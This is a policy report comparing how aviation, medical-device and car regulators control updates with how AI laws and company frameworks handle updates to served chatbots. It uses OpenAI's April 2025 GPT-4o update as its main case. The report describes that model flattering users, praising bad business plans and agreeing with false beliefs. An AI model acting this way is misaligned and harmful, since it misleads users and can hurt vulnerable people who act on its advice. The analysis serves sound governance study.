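In 2021, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that weaknesses in the FAA's guidance had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found that the FAA had followed the rule on changed products. The review team said the rule worked for individual changes but did not adequately address their combined effect, how systems interact or how pilots would respond.

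The process depended on accurate information about the design, and the FAA's information about MCAS was out of date. An engineer who reviewed the early version could reasonably have called it low-risk, but that judgement no longer applied once Boeing made the software more powerful.

### Reforms since 2020

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Airliner manufacturers now have to give the FAA "safety critical information", including details of any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew. They also have to disclose any later discovery or design change that would materially alter what they submitted. The duty applies even when the FAA has delegated the approval work.

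This description fits MCAS closely. If the law had been in force in 2016, Boeing would have had to tell the FAA about the system's added power. The FAA's draft policy statement, *Classification of Type Design Changes That Would Materially Alter Safety Critical Information*, adds that a manufacturer may not approve such a change as minor. These safeguards are useful, but they depend on the manufacturer to recognise that a change matters and report it honestly.

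The act also required the FAA to review its rules on changed products, and an advisory committee began work on this in 2024. The committee delivered its latest proposals in July 2026, in the FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026). The proposals have no effect unless the FAA adopts them.

Some of the proposals address weaknesses that the MAX exposed. The committee wants manufacturers to follow a standard method for finding every area that a change affects, and to repeat the search as they learn more about the design. If Boeing had done this each time it changed MCAS, it might have noticed the effects on pilots' workload and training. The committee also recommends a process for public comment when the FAA lets a manufacturer meet an older standard because meeting the latest one would be impractical.

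Other proposals would clarify when a manufacturer needs a new type certificate. The FAA would base its decision on how much the finished aircraft as a whole differed from a "reference type design". The committee also proposed that a change in only one of the four criteria (design, power, thrust or weight) should no longer be enough to require a new certificate.

It is less clear that the proposals would bring old designs up to date. The FAA currently considers how safety standards have developed since the original approval when it decides whether a change is significant. The committee wants to remove this factor. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had wanted the FAA to identify when an old design could no longer support the safety advances in the latest rules, and the committee's proposal seems to move away from that goal. An international group of regulators had warned that one of the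 committee's earlier definitions could lead the FAA to classify fewer changes as significant, and the committee then simplified that definition.

### Machine learning on aircraft

Machine learning is hard to fit into this system because engineers don't write its behaviour line by line. A neural network may contain thousands of weights, and nobody can trace each one to a requirement for the aircraft. The FAA therefore concludes in its 2024 AI roadmap that existing software guidance is inadequate for these systems, although it expects the underlying safety regulations to work.

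The roadmap separates "learned AI" from "learning AI". Learned AI finishes its training before approval and stays fixed in service. For example, a manufacturer might train a system to recognise runways, test it and install the same version on every aircraft. The manufacturer could collect images from those aircraft to train a better version, but each new version would have to go through safety assurance before use. The FAA accepts that this limits how often manufacturers can update such systems, and wants methods that match the amount of checking to the size of the revision.

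Learning AI keeps changing while the aircraft is in service. A runway system that uses it might adjust itself after every landing, so two aircraft that left the factory with identical software could soon behave differently. It might also learn something false from a week of unusual weather. Nobody could approve every version, so the FAA thinks manufacturers would have to show that the learning process itself is safe. The agency treats this as a research problem and suggests that new rules might require constant monitoring or repeated certification.

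For now, the FAA wants companies to gain experience with small drones, experimental aircraft and functions whose failure would do little harm. Developers have already used machine learning to build the risk models in the latest standards for avoiding collisions between aircraft.

Manufacturers broadly accept the distinction. In *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation*, the Aerospace Industries Association agrees that learning AI needs new regulatory approaches, but considers current certification "largely suitable" for learned AI. It also argues that regulators should not demand more of AI than of any other technology that carries the same risk. That is a reasonable goal, but engineers who can't explain how a network reaches its answers may need much more testing to show that it is equally safe.

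## Would aircraft-style change control work for served models?

If the United States had regulated chatbots like airliners in April 2025, OpenAI would have held a type certificate for GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and an agency with powers like the FAA's would have overseen changes to it. No such agency exists, but applying aviation's change-control steps to that month's update shows where they could have caught the model's flattery.

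### The GPT-4o update as a design change

The agency would first need a type design, an exact description of the approved product. It would have to cover the system prompt, default settings, safety filters and routing as well as the weights, because all of these shape the answers. In one respect this description would be easier to write than an aircraft's, since copies of a file are identical and two aircraft from the same factory always differ slightly. But the type design would also have to describe how the model should behave, because nobody can tell from the weights whether a model will praise a bad business plan, the way an engineer can calculate from drawings how much load a wing will bear. OpenAI's Model Spec, which already discouraged sycophancy, could have been a starting point.

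OpenAI would then have had to classify the update as major or minor. It expected the effect to be fairly subtle, so it would probably have called the change minor and approved it by a method the agency had already accepted. But there was a good case for calling it major, because the update involved new post-training, which can alter a model's answers on any subject, and some expert testers had noticed a change in tone. OpenAI concluded afterwards that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". If the agency had treated all new post-training as major, the update would have been classified as major regardless of what OpenAI expected.

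For a major change, OpenAI would have had to submit evidence, and the agency would have seen the same test scores and A/B results that persuaded OpenAI. Alp explains that testing in aviation is closely linked to showing that a design complies with particular regulations. If the agency had no standard on flattery, it would have had little reason to ask OpenAI to test for it.

The evidence would also have had to cover every area the change affected, and this requirement was the most likely to expose the fault. OpenAI was adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Anyone listing its possible effects could well have included "agreeing with users", especially as staff had already discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o. An aviation-style hazard review could have raised the same concern. Either would have given someone a reason to write a few dozen test conversations about bad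 plans. But hazard reviews can fail, as Boeing's outdated assessments for MCAS show.

An AI agency would find it at least as hard as the FAA does to hire enough specialists, so it might also delegate approvals to company employees, and the person approving the update might have worked for OpenAI. If one of the testers had needed to sign a finding that the model met the standard, refusing might still have stopped the release. But the tester would have had to name the requirement the model failed, which is hard to do from a feeling that the model was slightly off.

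After the release, the agency could have ordered a fix, as the FAA does with airworthiness directives. The agency would hardly have acted faster than OpenAI, which changed the system prompt within days. But the order could have required OpenAI to list every affected product, including the alias "chatgpt-4o-latest", which OpenAI's published accounts don't address. It could also have set a standard for the replacement, since the version OpenAI restored may still have been too agreeable.

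### Where chatbots differ from aircraft

Aviation defines a minor change as one with "no appreciable effect" on airworthiness, but there is no agreed equivalent for a chatbot's behaviour. Engineers can weigh an aircraft before and after a change, and researchers can measure shifts in a model's answers, but the size of a shift is a poor guide to its importance. Logprob tracking can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which no user would notice, while OpenAI's usual scores looked good for the April 2025 update.

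An agency could set limits on particular tests. For example, it might reject a new version if its rate of endorsing users' false beliefs is more than 1 percentage point higher than the old version's. But a model could meet every limit and still get worse at something nobody had chosen to test.

Small changes also combine in ways that are hard to predict. Aviation has this problem too, as the reviewers of the 737 MAX pointed out, but it is worse in a neural network because the same parameters produce every answer. A company with ten small changes can combine two or more of them in 1,013 ways. It only has to test the combination it plans to release, but if that one fails, it may have to train and test many of the others to find out which changes are responsible.

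Served models also change much faster than aircraft. Certifying the MAX took about five years, while OpenAI moved the alias "chat-latest" to a new model about every six weeks in 2026. If each review took two months, OpenAI would have a new version ready before the agency finished reviewing the last one.

An airliner is also certified only for use within set operating limits, whereas people use ChatGPT for whatever they like. An agency that approved GPT-4o at its launch in 2024, when fewer people asked ChatGPT for personal advice, might not have considered what the model would say to someone with an eating disorder.

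Aviation doesn't have a finished method for AI that other industries could copy. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), which combines a review of standards with expert interviews, notes that traditional standards assume deterministic behaviour and logic that engineers can verify. Chatbots are updated while in service, and the paper finds that aviation guidance on AI at that stage remains vague or leaves the process to developers and operators.

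### Where the comparison holds

A design fault in an aircraft affects every aircraft of that design, and a fault in a served model can affect all its users. The fault can spread much faster in a chatbot, since airlines take delivery of new aircraft over years, while OpenAI moved ChatGPT's users to the flattering model in about a day. Most of those users came to no serious harm, so one bad answer is usually far less harmful than a crash. But ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, and 5,000 people would have acted on dangerous advice if one in 100,000 had done so.

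In both industries, the maker also assesses much of its own work. The Boeing 737 MAX shows that an outside regulator helps only if it has enough specialists and current information about the design.

Aircraft and served models are most alike in the changes that a company considers too small to report. OpenAI chose not to announce the GPT-4o update, much as Boeing failed to send the FAA documents about the added power of MCAS. US law would now require Boeing to disclose that change.

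A similar rule for AI could list changes that a company must always report, such as a new reward signal or a new default reasoning time. An inspector could check for these changes without judging how much the model's behaviour had shifted. This seems more workable than asking companies to predict which updates will have an appreciable effect.

### The case for updating quickly

Requiring an agency to approve each change would keep known faults in service longer. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in about 24 hours, whereas the 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months. If an agency had needed a week to approve the rollback, hundreds of millions of people could have spent that week using a model that everyone agreed was faulty. OpenAI fixed the image bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna three days after releasing the models, and customers would have gained nothing by waiting for an official to approve the fix.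 Fixes for new jailbreaks are even more urgent.

Slow approval can also make updates riskier. If every application takes months, a company has a reason to put many changes into one large release, which makes it harder to trace a fault to its cause.

The contrast with the MAX is a little unfair, because OpenAI had a working earlier version to return to, while airlines could not turn a MAX back into an older 737. Regulators also had to be much surer of the MAX repair, because a mistake could kill everyone on board. Still, an agency could answer much of the objection by letting companies return to an approved version without asking first.

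A quick rollback helps only after somebody has noticed the fault. OpenAI's faulty update was in use for about five days, including one for the rollback. Anthropic's routing fault in 2025 lasted 30 days. Instant rollbacks would have spared users about a day of the flattery and hardly any of the misrouting. A rollback also can't help someone who has already quit a job or stopped eating on the model's advice.

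Medicine has the same difficulty with slow declines. According to *AEGIS* (2026), the adverse event database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cannot record a gradual loss of performance because such a loss isn't a reportable event. If software misses slightly more tumours each month, for example, there may never be a single incident to report.

Checks before release are most valuable for catching faults that users are unlikely to report, such as a slight tendency to agree with them too readily.

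### Approving changes in advance

The FDA can approve some future changes to a device together with the original device. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, and if the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one. The agency proposed the idea for AI software in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022.

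FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan with three parts. The manufacturer first lists the planned changes, which should be few, specific and testable. It then writes a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, and testing and releasing each new version, with pass marks set in advance. If a version fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it should record the result and not release that version. Finally, the manufacturer assesses the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. The current edition (2025) recommends the same three parts.

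The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original, which guards against slow decline. Suppose a plan allows a loss of up to 3 points, and each of five updates makes the software 2 points worse. Every update would pass a comparison with its predecessor, but the software would end up 10 points worse than the version the FDA approved. A comparison with the original would stop the second update, because the total loss would be 4 points.

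One of the agency's hypothetical examples shows the limits. A hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. After retraining, the manufacturer finds that the model can also predict instability. The plan does not cover prediction, so the manufacturer would need a new application to offer the monitor for that purpose.

Every change must stay within the device's intended use, and changing the plan itself generally requires a new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the current edition of the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application. The guidance is not binding, but the plan has legal force once the FDA authorises it. Departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seize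 the device or seek a court order.

### A lung scan program that changed under a plan

Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. It runs in the cloud, so its maker, IMVARIA, can update it centrally, much as OpenAI updates ChatGPT. The FDA authorised the first version, which used only the scan, in 2024 with a change control plan. The second version also considers age, sex and how much air the patient can breathe out.

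In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026), Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, some of whom work for IMVARIA, ran both versions on the same 300 patients.

| Correct results | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Among 83 patients with the disease | 34 | 37 |
| Among 217 patients without it | 188 | 191 |

The plan required evidence that version 2 was less than 10 percentage points worse on each measure. For patients with the disease, version 2 plausibly performed anywhere from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better, so the update passed. The evidence doesn't show that version 2 is better, because the differences could be due to chance.

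The two versions disagreed on about ten patients. Judging by the totals, version 2 was right about eight of them and wrong about two whom version 1 had classified correctly, so even a careful update to a narrow product produced a couple of negative flips.

IMVARIA kept version 1 in service for patients without a breathing measurement, who made up 29 of the 300 patients. Chatbot providers could also keep an old version available for users who depend on it, though they would have to pay for the servers.

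### How many manufacturers use these plans

Most AI medical devices have no predetermined change control plan, although the counts disagree. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a research letter in JAMA Health Forum that found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised between 2023 and 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 among the 168 devices authorised in 2024. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint, found 22 in radiology alone in 2025. The last two counts total 50, which is more than the 43 reported for the whole period.

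Part of the confusion may come from the FDA's records. For 9 of the 34 radiology devices with plans in the preprint, the agency's database did not match its summaries of the individual devices.

Use of these plans seems to have grown since the FDA finalised its guidance in December 2024. Of those 34 radiology devices, 22 received clearance in 2025. In *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, the consultancy Innolitics counted 12 authorisations in a single quarter that referred to a plan.

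The public can see only part of these plans. According to the radiology preprint, the public summaries did not mention continuous monitoring or say how far performance could drift before the manufacturer had to retrain the model. A hospital can therefore learn that its software may change but not what would prompt a change.

### What a change control plan for a chatbot would need

A plan of this kind might have stopped the GPT-4o update. It would have made OpenAI assess how its changes affected one another and compare the combined model with the version the agency first approved. If the protocol had included a test of whether the model endorsed bad ideas, the new model would probably have failed it. Somebody would still have had to think of that test, but the company would have had to choose its tests long before a popular new model was ready to release.

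The main obstacle is that served models have no specific intended use. The FDA can approve a change to a lung scan program because it knows what the program is for, but a served model is meant to answer anything a user asks. The FDA's plans list the changes a company may make. For served models, an agency might have to do the reverse and list the behaviour that must not get worse, such as how the model responds to delusions or suicidal thoughts, leaving the company free to change everything else. The agency would also need to add tests as people found new uses. The FDA normally expects a manufacturer to apply again when it changes its plan, which would be too slow for this.

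Medical companies that build products on someone else's served model have a more immediate problem. Zhou points out that they may need a new assessment or have to notify the regulator if a provider's update significantly changes how their product behaves. Suppose a clinic's diagnostic software used an alias, and the provider pointed the alias to a new model. The software's maker could then be outside its authorised plan without having done anything. Using a snapshot would postpone the problem until the provider retired that snapshot, when the maker would need a plan that already covered the switch to another model.

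### How car makers approve software updates

Car makers can also change a product after selling it. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, governs how they update vehicle software, whether in a workshop or over the internet. Before a manufacturer can get approval for a new type of vehicle, it needs a certificate for its software update management system, the process it uses to prepare, check and record updates. An approval authority checks the system, and the certificate has an expiry date.

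UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires vehicle manufacturers to record, among other things, each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, whether any of those systems have type approval, and confirmation that the update passed its tests. The manufacturer must also consider whether earlier test results still cover the modified vehicle. If an update affects the existing approval, the manufacturer may need to have that approval extended, according to the software company itemis.

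Asking whether old test results still apply after a change would also be useful for AI. Hardly any of a chatbot's earlier results would be certain to still apply after new post-training, while nearly all would be after a change to the app's layout.

The regulation also links software versions to approvals through an identifier called an RXSWIN. The testing company UL gives the example of steering software, which falls under UN Regulation No. 79 and would have an identifier beginning with "RX79", followed by a version number. An inspector can read the version through a standard socket in the car and check it against the approval. UL adds that if an update fails or stops halfway, the manufacturer must be able to restore the previous state.

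Before an update, the manufacturer has to tell the driver what the update is for, any changes to the vehicle's functions and how long it will take. Afterwards, the driver must be able to find out whether the update worked. ChatGPT's users received much less information in April 2025.

Even so, approvals designed for new-car sales are awkward for software that keeps changing. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks the negotiations, lists a proposal to let manufacturers seek separate approvals for software in new cars and in cars already on the road. Germany has also reported problems in a case where one country's authority certified a manufacturer's update system and another country's authority approved the vehicle. It wants the same authority to do both. The UK objects that this would have huge consequences for manufacturers that deal with several authorities.

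### Would the car rules suit a chatbot?

OpenAI might well have passed an audit of its update process in April 2025, since it had tests, expert reviewers and a way to roll back updates. It could then have filled in the record for the GPT-4o update honestly, and the record would not have mentioned flattery. Auditors check whether a company has a sound process and follows it, but OpenAI's process had no test for flattery, and nobody had required one.

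The identifiers would have helped more. If ChatGPT had displayed a version number that changed on 24 April, users who got strange answers could have linked them to the update straight away. The number would have to change with the system prompt, filters and default settings as well as the weights. Claude Code would then have shown a new version when Anthropic lowered its reasoning effort in March 2026. But the number should not change whenever a request reaches a different server, or it would be as unhelpful as OpenAI's system fingerprint.

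The car system also depends on other regulations. "RX79" is informative because Regulation No. 79 sets steering requirements that an authority can test a car against. No equivalent regulation covers a chatbot's honesty or its treatment of vulnerable people. Without one, an identifier could show which version a person had used but not whether that version met any standard.

An agency could adopt the identifiers and notices first, since they require no agreement on how a chatbot should behave and would barely delay an update. FDA-style pass marks would take much longer to negotiate and could start by covering a few serious risks.

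### Proposals for aviation-like certification

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization, modelled partly on the UN agency for civil aviation. It would certify countries whose oversight of AI met international standards, and other countries could refuse to import goods made using uncertified countries' AI. The organisation would not certify companies or individual AI projects, so national regulators would decide whether an update like the one to GPT-4o needed approval.

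Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, recommend the documentation and outside checks that aviation requires for software. They argue that these rules helped innovation by making companies' legal liability clearer. They also suggest that a federal body could certify AI developers' safety practices. They expect mandatory certification to face political resistance, so they suggest that a cap on what developers must pay after an accident, like the one US law gives the nuclear industry, could encourage them to seek certification voluntarily.

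Updates would complicate such a bargain. If a certificate covered only one version of a model, a developer could lose its protection whenever it released another, so it would have a strong reason to consult the certifier first and perhaps to delay useful fixes. If the certificate covered the developer's general practices, as Kierans and colleagues seem to intend, updates could continue at the usual pace, but the certifier might not know any better than anyone else whether a particular update was faulty.

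Better documentation of the April 2025 GPT-4o update would have helped even if the update hadn't required approval. A file on the update would have shown the new reward signal, the lack of a sycophancy test and the testers' doubts in one place.

Researchers disagree about how closely AI rules should follow those of other dangerous industries. Kierans and colleagues describe one group that would transfer existing controls with only small adjustments. Rismani and colleagues, whom they cite, found that hazard analysis methods from aviation and medical devices reveal problems in machine learning systems, but that companies also need to keep monitoring the systems after release. Koessler and Schuett would combine tools from finance, nuclear energy and the containment of dangerous germs. Kierans and colleagues favour this more selective approach.

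They also accept an objection Kapoor has made to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, part of which is that AI does not cause harm in separate, unmistakable disasters. That part also applies to comparing AI with aircraft. After a crash, investigators know when and where it happened and which aircraft was involved, but when a chatbot becomes too agreeable, someone first has to notice the problem.

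## What do AI laws and company policies require when a model is updated?

Laws in force in the European Union and California require AI companies to reassess or report on a model after some updates. A similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under all three, the company initially decides whether an update is big enough to trigger the requirements.

### When the EU treats an updated model as a new one

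The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. These models can do many different tasks and include the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they could do harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model that its provider retrains after release as the same model. The model's lifecycle begins with its large first training run, and anything the provider does to it afterwards is further development of that model. OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o would therefore all count as versions of one model. An earlier draft included a test under which a provider's own changes could have created a new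 model, but according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the final text applies that test only to changes made by other companies.

Providers' duties last as long as the model does, including when they update it. They have to keep its technical documentation up to date and assess its systemic risks continuously, not only at launch.

A company that modifies another developer's model, such as a bank fine-tuning one for its help desk, takes on a provider's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the Commission checks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. It expects few modifications to reach that level at present.

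Computing power is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. Kaplan made small models noticeably worse with only 6,000 medical questions and answers, a tiny fraction of their original training. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) notes that the guidelines are not specific about what makes a change significant, and encourages companies to consider this carefully.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that reads the Act differently risks enforcement action.

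### Updates under the EU's Code of Practice

A provider of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can show that it complies with the Act by following the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to show compliance in some other way, and the Commission warns that they may get more requests for information, including about changes to their models.

Signatories write a Model Report for each model with systemic risk, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. They must update the report if they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has "materially undermined" their explanation. One of the Code's examples is a material change in a model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances". Propensities are tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive, and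 affordances include the tools the model can use. Such a change could come from further post-training, new tools or more computing power for each answer.

This wording suits served models well because it covers much more than new weights. For example, if a company gave a chatbot access to users' email, it might have to update the report even though the model was the same.

The company decides whether it has reasonable grounds. If it does and the change is deliberate, it must finish a full risk assessment and the new report before releasing the change. If it discovers a problem later, it only has to update the report within "a reasonable amount of time". The company should get the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. A company acting in good faith can delay this by up to 15 business days if it sends an interim report.

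Signatories also must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this if the model hasn't changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

To use that last exception, a company compares the new model with one that has been through a full assessment or was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The company can skip testing by outside evaluators for a particular risk if it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that risk, the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the company knows of nothing else that would materially increase the risk. This makes sense for a small update, but the benchmarks measure particular dangers, so a new version that flattered users more but knew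 no more about biological weapons could count as similarly safe for the weapons risk.

Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at points they choose and justify, such as after a certain amount of time or extra training. They also monitor their models after release, and the Code suggests doing this by collecting user feedback and watching social media. Users were the first to notice several of the faults that Anthropic and OpenAI later admitted, so this monitoring could be as useful as the tests.

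The company shares most of the resulting paperwork only with the AI Office. It publishes a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, so a ChatGPT user might never learn that an update led to a new report.

### California, New York and Congress

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so updates can push a model over the threshold.

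A developer has to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives the release date, intended uses, any general restrictions and a way to contact the developer. If the developer and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, the report also has to summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. The developer can put all of this in a system card.

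SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to report. A California State Assembly analysis describes this as a "very light-touch approach" that sets no particular standards for the disclosures. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a developer that breaks the law, for example by making false claims about following its own framework. But a developer takes on more legal risk if it sets itself a precise test, because a vague framework is hard to break.

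In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. The dispute concerned a new model, so it did little to clarify when an update to an existing model requires a report.

A separate California law requires developers to publish documentation on the data they used to train a generative AI system before they make the system, or a "substantial modification" to it, available to Californians.

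New York's RAISE Act largely follows SB 53. Both laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and require developers to report on new or substantially modified models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The RAISE Act does not cover a company that only uses another company's model through an API. As in California, the developer's framework must explain when models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

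New York could still end up with a stricter rule, because its RAISE Act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write detailed rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). That office might be the first public body in the United States to define "substantial modification". Developers will also have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

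Congress has not passed an equivalent law. The Trump administration wants comprehensive federal legislation to replace separate state laws, which puts it at odds with New York. Anthropic proposed its own federal law in 2025. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), the company says developers should have to update their system cards "if models are substantially modified", the same undefined phrase that California uses.

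### What the companies' own frameworks cover

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The document serves as OpenAI's safety framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU Code. OpenAI also still uses its older Preparedness Framework, which it says goes beyond the law in places.

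On updates, OpenAI's wording is narrower than the Code's.

| | EU Code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Example of a change that requires a new report | Capabilities, propensities or affordances change materially | Capabilities change materially |
| When a six-monthly update is unnecessary | Capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed | Capabilities have not materially changed |
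| Deadline for a deliberate change | Before release | None given |
| Lighter tests | Companies "will" run them at suitable points | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them |

The most important omission from OpenAI's examples is "propensities", meaning a model's tendencies. GPT-4o's tendencies changed when it became more flattering, but it didn't gain a new ability. OpenAI's internal rules may be closer to the Code, since the framework is only a summary and gives the capability change as one example among several, but outsiders can hold the company only to the summary.

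OpenAI's framework also gives no explicit test for when a model is "substantially modified", although SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company decides. The framework's passage on updating reports applies only to models covered by the EU's AI Act. Californians therefore cannot learn from the framework which ChatGPT updates would lead to a new transparency report.

For SB 53, Anthropic has a separate framework that covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. The company also keeps its older voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind's equivalent is its Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 of which dates from September 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

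### Which releases get a system card

Anthropic publishes detailed system cards when it launches new models. OpenAI wrote in its account of the April 2025 update that it describes its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches". It tested for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons only if a model might be at the frontier. It reserved red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, for frontier models and risky new product features. An ordinary update to GPT-4o could therefore reach hundreds of millions of people without a system card, tests for those risks, or red teaming.

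A published safety report can describe a different version from the one people use. By April 2025, OpenAI had retrained GPT-4o several times since its launch a year earlier, so any safety results from the launch described an older version. The version can also differ between two products on the same day, as Kirgis and colleagues found with GPT-4o in the API and in the ChatGPT app.

Companies can keep system cards current if they make the effort. Anthropic rewrote the card for Claude Fable 5 two days after release, when it made the model's hidden limits visible. But that was after a public outcry, and companies are less likely to update a card for a change that nobody complains about.

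The EU Code partly addresses this problem by requiring companies to test a model in conditions that match its expected use, including the tools it will have, and to give evaluators information such as the system prompt where appropriate. SB 53 lists what a transparency report must contain, but the list includes no equivalent requirement.

### Would the GPT-4o update have triggered these rules?

Suppose all of these rules had been in force when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025.

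| Rule | Would the update have triggered it? |
|---|---|
| EU guidelines: new model | No |
| EU Code: full assessment and new report | Arguable, but OpenAI would probably have decided not |
| EU Code: lighter tests | Probably, if OpenAI had chosen updates as a trigger |
| EU Code: serious incident report | Only if OpenAI linked the model to serious harm |
| SB 53: transparency report | Probably not |
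| California's training data law | Possibly |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not |
| OpenAI's 2026 framework | No new report, but possibly lighter tests |

Under the EU guidelines, GPT-4o would have remained the same model however much its behaviour changed, because OpenAI itself was developing it further.

The Code is the hardest to apply to the GPT-4o update. The update involved further post-training and changed the model's propensities, which is close to the Code's own example. But a company has to write a new report only if the change undermines its reasons for accepting the model's systemic risks. If OpenAI had accepted those risks because GPT-4o couldn't help anyone build a weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, making the model more flattering would not have undermined that reasoning.

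The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Manipulation sounds closest to flattery, but the Code describes it as "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" that targets large populations or powerful people. GPT-4o's flattery doesn't seem to fit that description, because the model flattered everyone and nobody was directing it towards a goal.

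Companies must also look for systemic risks beyond the Code's four categories, and the Code's list of examples to consider includes risks to "public mental health". A regulator could have argued that the flattering GPT-4o posed such a risk. OpenAI could have replied that a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced models, whereas much weaker chatbots also flatter people. OpenAI's current framework uses the same four categories as the Code, and none of them covers mental health.

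The timing would also have favoured OpenAI. Before release, the update had scored well on tests and OpenAI expected a subtle change, so it could have honestly said that it had no reasonable grounds to write a new report. By the time it had such grounds, it was already rolling the update back.

If OpenAI had carried out a full assessment anyway, it might well have found the problem. The Code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and, normally, outside evaluators. Someone with a few weeks to talk to the model would probably have noticed that it praised every business plan. The lighter tests would have been less likely to help, since the Code allows them to be entirely automated and they would probably have covered the same four risks. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

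The Code's rules on serious incidents do cover everyday harm. If OpenAI had thought it reasonably likely that GPT-4o had seriously damaged someone's mental or physical health, it would have had 15 days to tell the AI Office, or 10 days if someone had died. But OpenAI would first have had to learn of the case, and a report to the AI Office doesn't warn other users.

SB 53 might not have covered GPT-4o. OpenAI hasn't published how much computing power it used to train the model, and a model from 2024 could easily have been below the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If GPT-4o was above the threshold, OpenAI would have decided whether the update was a substantial modification, and it considered the update too minor to announce.

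Even a transparency report would probably not have mentioned flattery, because SB 53 is about catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or attacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Bad advice that seriously harmed 60 people in 60 separate conversations would not have met this definition. The RAISE Act would have had the same gaps unless New York's new office had written broader rules.

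California's training data law is more likely to apply because it isn't limited to catastrophic risk. If the update had counted as a substantial modification, OpenAI would have had to publish documentation on its training data, which might have mentioned users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. An expert could have guessed from such a mention that the model might become more agreeable, but most users would not have read the documentation.

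The rule that best fits the update is OpenAI's own promise, made a week later, to announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models and list their known limitations, though no regulator enforces that promise.

### How much should companies have to report?

One argument for reporting every material change is that companies misjudge their own updates, as OpenAI did in April 2025. When the law also lets a company choose the test for a "substantial" change, the company has an incentive to set a high threshold.

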